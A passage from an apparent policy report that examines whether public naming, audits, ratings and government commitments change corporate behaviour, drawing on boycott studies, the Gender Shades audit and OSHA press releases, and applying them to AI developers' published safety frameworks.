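Coverage also prompted companies to divert attention by publicising their good works. McDonnell and King (2013), in *Keeping up Appearances*, counted press releases about good works, such as charity, environmental programmes and support for the arts, in the six months before and after 221 boycotts. They compared each target with a company that was not boycotted, was similar in size and reputation, and had issued a similar number of such releases.

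The targets' average rose from 2.42 to 3.37, while the other companies' average fell slightly. None of the new press releases mentioned the boycott. Each additional newspaper article about a boycott raised the rate of these press releases by 12%, and companies in the top third of the *Fortune* ranking issued them at a 30% higher rate than those in the middle third.

Some of the good works were no doubt real, but they were not what the boycotters had asked for. Announcing them is roughly what the decision rule predicts for a company that wants to limit the damage cheaply, since a press release costs far less than a new supply chain. An AI developer could likewise answer a complaint about how it tests its models by announcing a research grant, and anyone who counted announcements would wrongly conclude that the pressure had worked.

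In *Social Protest and Corporate Change*, Dixon, Martin and Nau (2016) studied longer corporate campaigns in the 1990s and early 2000s to find which combinations of conditions went with success. Wide-ranging protest helped activists when they targeted highly visible firms and when supportive government action or heavy media scrutiny accompanied it. This is the most direct support for the idea that visibility makes companies yield. But the method identifies combinations that tend to lead to an outcome, so it doesn't measure how much visibility adds. The study also found several combinations that tended to lead to success, and several that tended to lead to results that suited the company.

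Repeated pressure may have slower effects that a study of single boycotts would miss. McDonnell and colleagues followed 300 large American companies from 1993 to 2009. Those that activists frequently boycotted were more likely to publish a social responsibility report or set up a board committee on the subject. Companies that had taken these steps were later more likely to concede to shareholders' proposals on social issues, or let shareholders vote on them, instead of asking the financial regulator for permission to exclude them.

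The report or committee may have been created as a defence, but it gave outsiders information and made some directors responsible for asking questions. Even a response that exists only on paper can therefore make later changes more likely. If AI developers behave the same way, a safety framework that changes nothing in its first year could still be useful to critics two years later.

All these findings come from companies that were already fairly prominent. King's 2011 sample, for example, included only boycotts that appeared in at least one of five national newspapers and targeted a publicly traded company. The studies can compare more and less admired targets, but they can't show what an obscure company does when hardly anyone notices its shortcomings.

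### How obscure companies benefit from other companies' care

People often judge an industry as a whole, especially when they can't tell its members apart. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that frontier AI developers share a reputation that one serious accident could damage. Trout, who works for an AI underwriting company, compares such an accident to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Every developer gains when the others prevent accidents, but each would prefer someone else to pay for the precautions.

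An invented example shows why the smallest companies have the least reason to pay for precautions. Suppose a serious accident at any developer would cost the whole industry $1 billion in lost business, shared out in proportion to sales. A $5 million precaution would lower the chance of an accident at the company that takes it by two percentage points, so it is worth $20 million to the industry. A developer with 40% of the industry's sales would save $8 million on average, so the precaution makes financial sense. A developer with 2% would save only $400,000 and lose money by taking it, even though the industry as a whole would gain four times what the precaution costs. The small company therefore has a reason to free-ride, benefiting from the industry's good name while others pay to protect it.

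This depends on market share more than on fame, although the two usually go together. It also depends on the public blaming the whole industry. If people blame only the company that had the accident, its rivals may gain customers, as QuitGPT hoped Google and Anthropic would gain them from OpenAI.

McDonnell and King provide some indirect evidence. They cite earlier research in which a crisis at a prominent firm often damaged the image of others in its industry. To check that differences between industries didn't explain their own results, they also matched a random 50 of their boycott targets with the company closest in size in the same industry. The matched companies were generally smaller and less admired than the targets, and their press releases about good works fell slightly after the boycott, from an average of 2.10 to 1.86. These companies evidently felt little need to defend the industry's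 name, or perhaps didn't think it was in danger.

A small company also has less to lose in a disaster because it can't pay out more than it owns. Suppose a start-up with $50 million in assets causes $10 billion of harm. It goes bankrupt after paying $50 million, and the victims or taxpayers bear the rest. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Even if the start-up knows that everyone would find out, it has little financial reason to spend more than $50 million to prevent the disaster. Richer companies have more to lose, although the worst accidents people fear from AI could bankrupt them too.

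### Why a famous company might resist and an obscure one might yield

A famous company can often resist pressure by hiring lawyers and publicists, reassuring investors and waiting for reporters to move on. King found that spare cash softened the effect of a boycott on share prices, and in 2017 he suggested that companies might do better to "wait it out" because so many boycotts were competing for attention. Customers may also have few good alternatives to a dominant company. *Do boycotts against McDonald's and Starbucks work?* (Mello-Klein, 2023) cites the marketing scholar Yakov Bart, who says that boycotts are often less likely to succeed against companies with a lot of market power.

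Leading companies may also have more to protect. McDonnell and colleagues note that firms at the top of their field often have power and interests tied to the status quo, which gives them reason to resist people who want to change it. This raises c in the decision rule. A month's delay to a new model hurts a company more if hundreds of millions of people are waiting for it, or if the company would lose first place to a rival.

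A small company may depend heavily on one customer or investor. Suppose an obscure start-up earns $30 million of its $40 million revenue from a single bank. If the bank threatens to leave unless the start-up allows an outside safety test, the start-up could lose that revenue even if no newspaper reports the dispute, because the bank already knows about the problem. The same dependence can work against safety if the bank wants a new model quickly and doesn't ask how the start-up tested it.

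Size can also make a company look more responsive than it is. Writing a safety framework takes people who know the subject, lawyers to check it and someone to answer questions afterwards. A company with thousands of employees can assign a team, while a start-up with 40 may have to take engineers off its product. Even when c is small in dollars, it may be a large share of the start-up's resources.

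McDonnell and King's results suggest that experience matters as much as prominence. Among companies that *Fortune* did not rank, those that had issued no press releases about good works before a boycott had less than a 1% chance of issuing at least four afterwards, while those that had already issued ten had a nearly 70% chance. For highly ranked companies, the chances were 8% and a little over 50%. Among companies that had already issued ten, then, the unranked ones were more likely to respond this way than the highly ranked ones. AI developers that already publish a lot about safety may also find it easy to publish more, whether or not anyone is pressing them.

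### What each explanation predicts

These explanations overlap, and several may be true of the same company. They do, however, predict different patterns.

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Famous companies have more to lose from exposure | They concede more often per campaign, mainly to cheap demands. Obscure companies start to concede when coverage reaches them. | Obscure companies concede just as often with no coverage |
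| Small companies free-ride on the industry's reputation | Developers with a small market share take fewer precautions, unless customers or regulators check each company separately | Small developers are as careful as large ones when nobody checks |
| Famous companies can afford to resist | Rich, admired companies refuse or change the subject, and give way mainly after their reputation slips | The richest and most admired companies concede soonest |
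| Small companies depend on one customer or investor | They change soon after that customer or investor asks, even in private | They ignore such requests until the press reports them |
| Large companies have the staff to respond | They publish more policies even where few people know them, without necessarily changing their practice | Equally famous small companies publish just as much |
| Repeated targeting changes how a company is run | Companies that activists have often targeted become easier to influence over the years | They become more resistant or don't change |

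Published policies are poor evidence of whether fame or size explains why a company gives way, because both explanations predict more of them from companies such as Google. Large companies that are little known in the West, such as Alibaba and ByteDance, make a better comparison. They should publish roughly as much about safety as Western companies with similar resources if staffing explains the difference, and less if Western publicity does. But Chinese law and a different set of critics could also explain a gap.

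Some demands are much harder to meet than others, so a fair test would make the same demand of a famous developer and an obscure one, then check what each had done in practice several months later.

The timing of a policy change can help show whether a company responded to public exposure or to private pressure from someone it depends on. A company that changes its policy two days after a newspaper investigation was probably responding to the story or to what it expected the story to cause. But if it changes its policy after a meeting with its largest investor, outsiders may never learn of the meeting. They would then record that an obscure company improved voluntarily, when its investor had asked it to.

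## Does naming a company change it, and does it change the companies left unnamed?

Most evidence that shaming works comes from the companies that were shamed. A few researchers have also tracked companies that nobody named, and one of these comparisons concerns AI. It began in 2017 with an audit of face-analysis software. The products are long out of date, but the researchers tested the software itself instead of relying on its makers' announcements. A follow-up added two companies that the first audit had left out.

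### How the Gender Shades audit worked

In an audit called Gender Shades, the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial products that guess from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman. One was from Microsoft, one was from IBM, and the third, Face++, was from the Chinese company Megvii. The researchers chose these companies partly for their market share and influence.

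Developers usually measured accuracy on photo collections with too few women and people with darker skin. In some well-known ones, up to 77.4% of the faces were male and up to 94.6% were lighter-skinned. A serious fault can go unnoticed in such a test. If darker-skinned women make up 5% of the photos and a product gets 35% of them wrong, those mistakes add less than two percentage points to its overall error rate.

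Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built a more balanced test set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from photographs of members of parliament. Women made up 44.6% of it and people with darker skin 46.4%. They calculated separate error rates for darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. In May 2017 all three products did worst on darker-skinned women.

The researchers borrowed their way of notifying the companies from computer security, where people who find a flaw warn the maker privately and allow time for repairs before they publish. On 19 December 2017 they sent the paper to all three companies with the company names removed. The *New York Times* named the companies when it reported the results on 9 February 2018, and Buolamwini presented the paper at a conference two weeks later. Naming several competitors together also put competitive pressure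 on them, because a company that did nothing would look worse once a rival had fixed its product.

IBM released a new version 66 days after the December notice, Microsoft after 189 days and Megvii after 190. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned Gender Shades when they announced their updates, so the timing was probably not a coincidence. IBM's update came only about two weeks after the *Times* article, which suggests its engineers had started work when they received the private notice.

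### What the follow-up found

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested the three products on 21 August 2018. It also tested products from Amazon and from Kairos, a small private company, neither of which Gender Shades had named. In the table, the gap is a product's error rate on the group where it did worst minus its error rate on the group where it did best.

| Company | Named in Gender Shades? | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
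|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Megvii | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | No | – | 6.6% | – | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | No | – | 8.7% | – | 31.4 points |

At the named companies, the error rate on darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's and Kairos's products, which had not been named, still misclassified 31.37% and 22.50% of darker-skinned women, respectively, but made no errors on lighter-skinned men.

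Few people in the West had heard of Megvii, yet its overall error fell further than Microsoft's or IBM's. Amazon, one of the most famous companies in the world, had the worst results of the five companies in 2018. Naming therefore seems to have mattered more than fame. Amazon was famous for its shop, though, and most of its customers had probably never heard that it sold face-analysis software.

The companies' public statements were a poor guide to their products. In the English-language posts and American news reports that Raji and Buolamwini searched, Megvii said the least about the audit. The founder of Kairos responded publicly to Gender Shades and spoke of his personal connection to the issue as a minority founder, but his company's product made more than four times as many errors as Megvii's.

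IBM's product improved, but IBM made the improvement look larger than it was. In its own version of the test, IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% on darker-skinned women, about a fifth of the 16.97% that Raji and Buolamwini measured. IBM had counted only the guesses about which its software was more than 99% confident, while Raji and Buolamwini counted every guess.

### How far to trust a comparison of five companies

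Nobody assigned the companies to the named and unnamed groups at random, and there were only five companies. The three named companies took the top three places in August 2018. If naming had no effect and the companies were otherwise alike, this would happen by chance one time in ten, because there are ten ways to pick three companies from five. Researchers would not normally treat that as firm evidence.

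Raji and Buolamwini also had no 2017 results for Amazon or Kairos, so they could not say how much either had improved. But Amazon almost certainly improved less than the companies that Gender Shades named. To match even the smallest improvement among those companies, 17.7 percentage points, Amazon's software would have had to start with an error rate of 49% on darker-skinned women, when random guessing would give 50%. Kairos would have had to start at about 40%, which is possible but higher than the error rate of any of the three products in the original audit.

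Amazon was also under some pressure in 2018, however. Raji and Buolamwini added it to the test because it had emerged that Amazon was promoting its face-recognition software to police. If that criticism prompted some improvement, or if Amazon learned from Gender Shades, the comparison understates the effect of naming. The companies may also differ in ways unrelated to the audit. Microsoft had the lowest error rate of the three at the start and might have fixed its product anyway.

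The improvement may also have been limited to the photographs and task used in the audit. Buolamwini and Gebru gave no company the photographs between the two tests, but their paper contained enough information to rebuild the set and tune a product to it. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face-recognition algorithms on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones.

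One of the repairs caused a new complaint because IBM built a more diverse collection of faces from Flickr photographs of people who had never agreed to appear in a face-recognition dataset.

### Amazon's reply and the retreat of 2020

Critics soon named Amazon too. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil-rights group, ran its own test of Amazon's software. Shareholders cited Gender Shades in a letter asking the company to stop selling the software to police. In its reply to the ACLU, Amazon objected to a proposed ban but did not address accuracy. It said life would be much worse if society outlawed new technology because some people might abuse it.

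The companies made much larger concessions in June 2020, during mass protests in the United States over racial equality. IBM left the face-recognition market. Microsoft said it would not let police use its product until Congress passed a law on it, and Amazon paused police use for at least a year. The audit contained no such proposals, and its results had been public for more than two years, so the protests probably explain the timing. But Gender Shades had given politicians and campaigners specific figures to quote, and some American cities, including San Francisco, had already moved to restrict or ban the technology.

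IBM had fixed less than the other two named companies, and still had the most left to fix, when it left the market. Its exit is hard to call a success or a failure, because it ended IBM's part in the problem without giving anyone a more accurate product.

### When regulators name one workplace, its neighbours improve

Much stronger evidence about unnamed companies comes from workplace safety. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects workplaces, began issuing press releases about employers with large fines. Its regional offices were supposed to publicise any fine above a cutoff of $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the rest. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used that rule to approximate an experiment. A factory fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but OSHA was more likely to publicise the first.

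An earlier draft, Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2017), explains the calculation. Johnson looked at later inspections of other workplaces in the same sector within 5 km of the fined one. Inspectors found 0.45 fewer violations at these neighbours when the fine was just above the cutoff. But OSHA followed its rule loosely, so crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points. Dividing 0.45 by 0.26 gives about 1.7 fewer violations per press release. Neighbours of workplaces fined just below the cutoff averaged 2.36 violations, so the reduction was 73%.

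According to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), other researchers found that an ordinary OSHA inspection leads to 48% fewer violations at the inspected workplace. A press release about a neighbour therefore reduced violations more than an inspection of the workplace itself. Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release. His draft had put the number at 40 or more, but that figure counted only workplaces within 5 km, and he said it was probably an underestimate.

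The effect faded with distance. Insurance Journal's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020) puts the reduction at about 36% within 10 km and about 30% within 50 km. Johnson found no effect at any distance on workplaces in other sectors. Where there was an effect, it lasted for at least three years. Serious accidents also fell, with nearby workplaces in the same sector having 47% fewer inspections prompted by a death or by an accident that put three or more workers in hospital.

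The evidence is weaker for the workplaces that OSHA named. They also appeared to improve, but there were so few repeat inspections that Johnson called the result only suggestive.

Hardly any of these employers can have been famous. Around the cutoff, 47% of the inspections were in manufacturing and 33% in construction. The effect depended on whether people nearby could act on the news. Johnson found a large improvement where unions were strong and none where they were weak. He estimated 3.9 fewer violations in the more unionised counties. The exact size is doubtful because the average for neighbours overall was 2.36 fewer, but he found the same contrast between states whose laws weaken unions and states without such laws. In a later presentation, Johnson (2022) added that press releases had larger effects in areas with strong local newspapers.

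Customers could act too. A week after OSHA publicised safety violations at a company that made flavourings, Starbucks stopped buying from it, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy. The public had probably never heard of the supplier, but dependence on a large buyer like Starbucks could make an obscure company give way under the decision rule in the previous section.

Employers may also have feared more inspections, since a press release reminded them that OSHA was active. Johnson tested one version of this idea, that managers read press releases to learn what inspectors were looking for. If so, they should have fixed mainly the violations described there, but other violations fell at least as much.

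### Environmental ratings and selective reports

Unlike OSHA, private raters cannot fine the companies they name, and their influence depends on whether investors, customers or staff take notice. Chatterji and Toffel (2010), in *How firms respond to being rated*, studied how several hundred companies responded to environmental ratings from a prominent agency that advised socially responsible investors.

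The agency was KLD, which also created the Domini 400 index. It extended its ratings to the 1,000 largest companies in a broad US stock-market index in 2001, and to the 2,000 smaller ones in 2003. KLD added these companies because of their size, not because they had volunteered or because activists had targeted them for pollution. This avoids much of the selection problem in studies of boycotts.

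Chatterji and Toffel found that newly rated companies with poor ratings later cut their toxic emissions more than unrated or better-rated companies did, according to the summary in *Can Ratings Have Indirect Effects?* (Sharkey and Bromley, 2015). They had expected the strongest response from companies that could improve cheaply or had more to gain. Some improvements cost little. For example, one maker of electrical equipment reduced its copper emissions by cutting wire more accurately, which lowered its margin of error from 10% to 7%.

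Knowing that an outsider will check may change a company's conduct even if the rating isn't poor. In their own data on 252 companies from 2000 to 2004, Sharkey and Bromley found that those with good, mixed or neutral ratings also cut emissions compared with unrated companies. These cuts appear to be real changes in practice, since US law requires the companies' factories to report their emissions and the government fines those that misreport.

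Companies have more freedom in voluntary reports and can fill them with flattering facts. A company that measures ten kinds of environmental damage could publish seven and leave out the three that cause 90% of the harm, and its report would still look thorough. This is called selective disclosure, and it is similar to the paper response.

Marquis, Toffel and Zhou's *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure* (2016) examined selective disclosure among 4,750 public companies headquartered in 45 countries, from 2004 to 2007. A working version of the paper reports that more environmentally damaging companies were less likely to disclose selectively, particularly in countries where they were more exposed to scrutiny and to international norms.

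This is probably because the worst polluters already have critics who would notice an omission. But the result concerns honest reporting, and a company can report its pollution accurately and go on polluting. The result is also a pattern across companies and countries, with nothing like OSHA's cutoff, so other national differences could explain part of it. In *The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure*, a summary for other sociologists, Marquis, Toffel and Zhou (2016) suggest that disclosure programmes should adapt their requirements to the conditions companies face in different countries.

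For AI developers, this kind of scrutiny applies mainly to what they publish about testing. A developer could report how often its chatbot refuses to write insults and leave out whether it helps people make weapons. Outside experts will probably notice if Google does this, but they are less likely to notice if the developer has few users in their country and publishes in a language they don't read.

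### When do unnamed companies change too?

Sharkey and Bromley suggest that unrated companies may copy the practices of highly rated ones or pick up new standards through trade associations. Unrated companies may also improve because they expect to be rated themselves. Similarly, employers without unions have sometimes raised wages to discourage their workers from forming one.

Sharkey and Bromley tested this with the KLD ratings and found that companies often cut emissions more when a larger share of their competitors had ratings. The strength of the link depended on whether the company itself was rated, whether its rating was good or bad, and often how much competition and regulation it faced. Spillover is therefore common but not automatic. After the Gender Shades audit, little of it reached the products of unnamed companies, even though one of them, Kairos, had plainly read the audit.

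**Hearing the news** should be the easiest condition for AI developers to meet. Local newspapers and trade magazines carried OSHA's press releases, so nearby companies in the same industry saw them. Frontier AI has only a few dozen serious developers, and their staff read the same papers and discussion sites and move between companies. Language may slow the news between China and the West, but companies that compete for the same programmers have good reason to follow each other closely.

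The condition most likely to fail is that unnamed companies expect to be next. The odds don't have to be high for them to expect this. In 2016 OSHA and its state counterparts inspected fewer than 1% of workplaces, and in Johnson's data about 1% of inspections led to a fine above the cutoff. An average workplace therefore had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of a publicised fine each year, but managers still reacted when a similar business nearby received one.

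Obscure AI developers have less reason to think that news about pressure on AI companies applies to them. In 2025 and 2026, campaigners repeatedly targeted the same few companies, often over issues specific to one of them. An executive at Moonshot or Mistral could read about all of those protests and reasonably conclude that their own company would not be targeted. If critics always name the same companies, the publicity may even reassure the rest. A published index that covers more developers each year would give lesser-known companies more reason to prepare.

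Spillover also depends on **a known fault with a feasible remedy**. OSHA's safety rules specified what employers had to fix, and the makers of face-analysis software could collect more varied photographs and measure the result. An AI developer that sees a rival criticised for releasing a model without a safety report can easily publish one of its own. It can do much less in response to a demand that the rival stop building advanced AI. Criticism of missing documents or specific defects should therefore spill over more often than criticism of the pace of development. Johnson's finding that press releases had no effect in other sectors is consistent with this, because a company that sells coding tools may see a scandal about a companion chatbot as irrelevant.

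Someone must also be able to punish a company that ignores the lesson. Few AI researchers belong to unions, but skilled staff and business customers can leave even a little-known developer. They have less power over open-weight models, because users can keep running a copy without dealing with the developer again.

Researchers could test these effects on chatbots more rigorously than Raji and Buolamwini could. They could measure the same fault in a dozen developers' models, publish the results for six chosen at random, and test all twelve again six months later. Comparing the two groups would show the effect of naming, apart from any spillover to the unnamed six. Measuring that spillover would require another group of developers who never heard about the results, and in an industry this small there may be none. The researchers would also have to withhold the other six results for six months,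 which would be hard to defend if the fault were dangerous.

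## Do the best-known companies keep more of their promises to governments?

Campaigners ask different things of different companies, which makes their successes hard to compare. But governments have twice asked a large group of AI companies, some famous and some obscure, to make the same promises. The White House did so in 2023, as did the British and South Korean governments at the Seoul summit in 2024. Neither set carried a penalty for breaking the promises, so a company that kept them had some other reason, such as protecting its reputation or hoping to avoid a law.

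### Promises to the White House

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect the trained parameters (weights) from theft, reward outsiders who find flaws, help users recognise AI-made pictures and sound, and report what their models can and cannot do.

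Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. They looked for answers in material that each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every question separately and agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). These six companies are the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes technical guidance on safety, and they averaged 74.4%. The other ten averaged 40.7%. IBM scored 53%, Nvidia and Salesforce 50%, Cohere 43%, and Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI 37%. Apple came last with 13%. (Wang and colleagues also list Adobe at 37%,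 but their averages only add up if it scored 50%.)

The July 2023 signatories averaged 69.0% and the September group 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. But six of the seven early signatories are the six Forum members, so comparing early signatories with later ones is nearly the same as comparing Forum members with non-members. Inflection, the seventh, did no better than most of the companies that signed later.

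Fame is a poor guide to how companies scored on the White House commitments. Nearly all the voters Alvarez and colleagues surveyed had heard of Apple, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, yet those five companies averaged 59%. OpenAI and Anthropic, which fewer voters recognised, had the two highest scores. Both companies' main business is building frontier models, which may matter more than name recognition.

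Apple's low score is partly unfair. The company had five months between signing and the cutoff, while every other company had at least 15. The scoring also favoured companies that make only text models. Fourteen of the 16 companies got full marks for labelling AI-made pictures and sound, many of them because they made no models that produce either. Four of the 30 questions were about labelling, so a text-only company could earn 13 percentage points, as much as Apple's whole score, without doing anything. Apple made models that produce pictures or sound, and got no points for labelling.

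A zero also doesn't prove that a company did nothing, because only one of the eight commitments was to report publicly. Eleven companies, including Meta, scored zero on protecting their model weights, but a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements private. Companies with large policy teams can write up what they do more easily than those with small teams, so the scores probably exaggerate how much their practices differ. The scores can also be too generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse.

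Even a company with a large staff can struggle to account for its promises. In December 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, asked the signatories what they had done. Amazon sent a general description 12 days after the deadline (Schrantz, 2025), and one of its employees had blamed the delay on staff absences. Google replied a day late but went through the commitments one by one. As evidence that it had kept its promise to share information with governments and other companies, it listed its signing of the Seoul commitments, a newer set of promises.

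Wang and colleagues had no scores from before July 2023 to compare with these. OpenAI and Anthropic had the best results, but they may already have been doing much of what they promised, in which case the White House changed little at either company.

### Who met the Seoul deadline?

The Seoul commitments included a promise that is much easier to check. Each company would publish a safety framework by the next summit, according to the copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. That summit was in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The framework had to set the thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not stay below those thresholds.

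MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, the coding start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI joined the original 16 signatories on 7 February 2025, days before the deadline.

In late 2025, 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. IBM and Samsung had published something narrower, and six companies had published nothing. Little seems to have changed since. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected every public version of these frameworks and still found only 12 developers with one. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies, found no full framework from Z.ai or Mistral as of 3 June 2026.

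The dates in this table come from Zhu, and the information on partial and missing frameworks comes from METR.

| Signatory | Visibility | First framework | Published by the Paris summit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Well known | 18 December 2023 | Yes |
| Google | Well known | 17 May 2024 | Yes |
| Meta | Well known | 3 February 2025 | Yes |
| Microsoft | Well known | 8 February 2025 | Yes |
| Amazon | Famous company, less known for its models | 9 February 2025 | Yes |
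| Nvidia | Famous company, less known for its models | 17 February 2025 | No, six days late |
| IBM | Famous company, less known for its models | Only a summary of existing practices | Partial |
| Samsung | Famous company, less known for its models | Only a framework for AI on its devices | Partial |
| Anthropic | Little known in early 2025, well known in the US since about 2026 | 19 September 2023 | Yes |
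| xAI | Known mainly through Grok | 20 August 2025 | Draft only, on 10 February |
| Naver | Lesser-known outside South Korea | 17 June 2024 | Yes |
| Magic | Lesser-known | 2 July 2024 | Yes |
| G42 | Lesser-known | 6 February 2025 | Yes |
| Cohere | Lesser-known | 11 February 2025 | Yes, on the last day |
| Mistral | Lesser-known outside France | None | No |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | Lesser-known | None | No |
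| MiniMax | Lesser-known | None | No |
| 01.AI | Lesser-known | None | No |
| Inflection | Lesser-known | None | No |
| Technology Innovation Institute | Lesser-known | None | No |

All six companies that published nothing are among the ten lesser-known ones. If six of the 20 companies were picked at random, all six would be lesser-known about once in 185 draws, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the two groups differ in more than fame. The six include all three Chinese signatories, and most of the six are much smaller than Google or Amazon. The commitments also cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so some of these companies could argue that they had no frontier model to write about.

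The two groups look more alike on punctuality. Six of the ten better-known companies published a full framework on time, as did four of the ten lesser-known ones. MiniMax and 01.AI had only days to meet the deadline, but they have had well over a year since.

The promise also required nothing new of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which had all published frameworks before the Seoul summit opened, Google by four days. There is better evidence that the summit mattered in February 2025, when Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon and Cohere all published within nine days and xAI released its draft on the day the Paris meeting began. This rush is hard to explain without the deadline, and it included both famous and obscure developers.

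### Why did some lesser-known companies publish?

South Korea's Naver published its framework less than four weeks after its government co-hosted the summit, perhaps because a company finds it harder to ignore a promise when its home government has staked some prestige on it. Government prestige and recognition at home weren't enough to make Mistral, France's best-known AI developer, meet the deadline. The deadline fell at a summit France was hosting, and Mistral is much better known in France than elsewhere.

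Magic published its framework in July 2024, seven months before it signed anything, so it can't have been keeping its Seoul promise, though it may have been copying companies that had made one. Abu Dhabi's G42 had help from SaferAI, a nonprofit that also rates other companies' frameworks. That help may have made up for a shortage of staff. Cohere sells its models to businesses, which may ask to see a safety policy before they buy.

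Mistral has defended its approach to safety in general. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, it responded to a failing grade in the Future of Life Institute's index by arguing that the index penalises open-weight developers. It said that businesses using its models decide how to adjust and deploy them, and can add the safety controls they need. This may be a reason to write a different kind of framework, but it doesn't justify having none. Meta was also releasing open-weight models when it published its framework. A developer that can't withdraw a model after release arguably has more need than others to decide in advance which models would be too dangerous to release.

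### How much do the frameworks promise?

A company can publish a framework on time and still promise little in it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all 12 frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave equal weight to how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them, how it reduces them and who is responsible for decisions. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "may consider".

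The table below gives their overall scores. Its last two columns show which frameworks contain conditions for halting a release or halting development, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

| Developer | Framework score | Conditions for halting release | Conditions for halting development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 33% | Yes | Yes |
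| G42 | 24% | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 21% | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | 18% | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | 18% | Yes | No |
| xAI | 16% | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | 16% | No | Yes |
| Magic | 11% | No | Yes |
| Naver | 10% | Yes | No |
| Cohere | 8% | No | No |

The Seoul text calls for both kinds of condition, but only six of the 12 frameworks had both. METR also found no thresholds for dangerous capabilities in the frameworks of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia, although thresholds were central to what the companies had promised.

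The four lesser-known developers averaged 13%, and the other eight averaged 22%. G42, the exception among the lesser-known developers, placed third, ahead of Meta, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon, largely because it promised yearly outside audits and set up a committee of senior staff to oversee AI risks. Its ranking should be read with some caution, because Stelling and colleagues did the work at SaferAI, the nonprofit that helped G42 write its framework. They disclosed this and published their reasons for every score.

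On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. Naver, for example, shared the top score with OpenAI for giving its board a clear role in decisions about risk. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the leading developers may have something to learn from smaller ones, or that smaller ones may find ambitious promises easy to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out. The decision rule described earlier would favour the second explanation, since a company risks little by making a promise that nobody will check.

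No company scored well. A developer that copied the best provision on every criterion from its rivals would still reach only 54%. Scores were low partly because the field is new and nobody yet has a reliable way to measure some of the risks. But most developers had also promised little about boards, auditors and risk officers, which are familiar from other industries. Seven of the 12 frameworks did not mention an internal audit.

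These scores measure commitments on paper, and a company's practice can be better or worse. Stelling and colleagues scored Meta slightly higher than Google DeepMind. AI Lab Watch, a project that also counted safety research and other activity, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

xAI shows how little a framework can restrain its author. Its draft of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July it released Grok 4, whose results on tests of hacking ability exceeded them. The final framework, published in August, no longer contained those thresholds. xAI had also committed to sharing the results of its safety tests, but it released Grok 4 without the usual document reporting them.

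### What happens to the promises afterwards?

Under the Seoul text, companies could change their approach, but they promised to explain any changes publicly, with reasons. Zhu checked how well they kept that promise by comparing 12 pairs of successive framework versions from seven developers. The comparison has 710 entries, each either an existing commitment followed into the next version or a new commitment.

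Zhu found that 75% of substantial changes to existing commitments (230 of 306) weakened them. The 230 include commitments that companies removed, and eight that they moved to another document or to a section of recommendations. The older versions contained about 540 commitments, so roughly 43% of all commitments became weaker, 14% became stronger and 43% stayed much the same.

The 75% also leaves out 173 new commitments. If each of these counted as an improvement, the record would be almost even, with 230 changes for the worse and about 250 for the better. But that would overstate how well the companies did, because a new promise to hold a yearly review doesn't make up for a lost promise to stop training a dangerous model.

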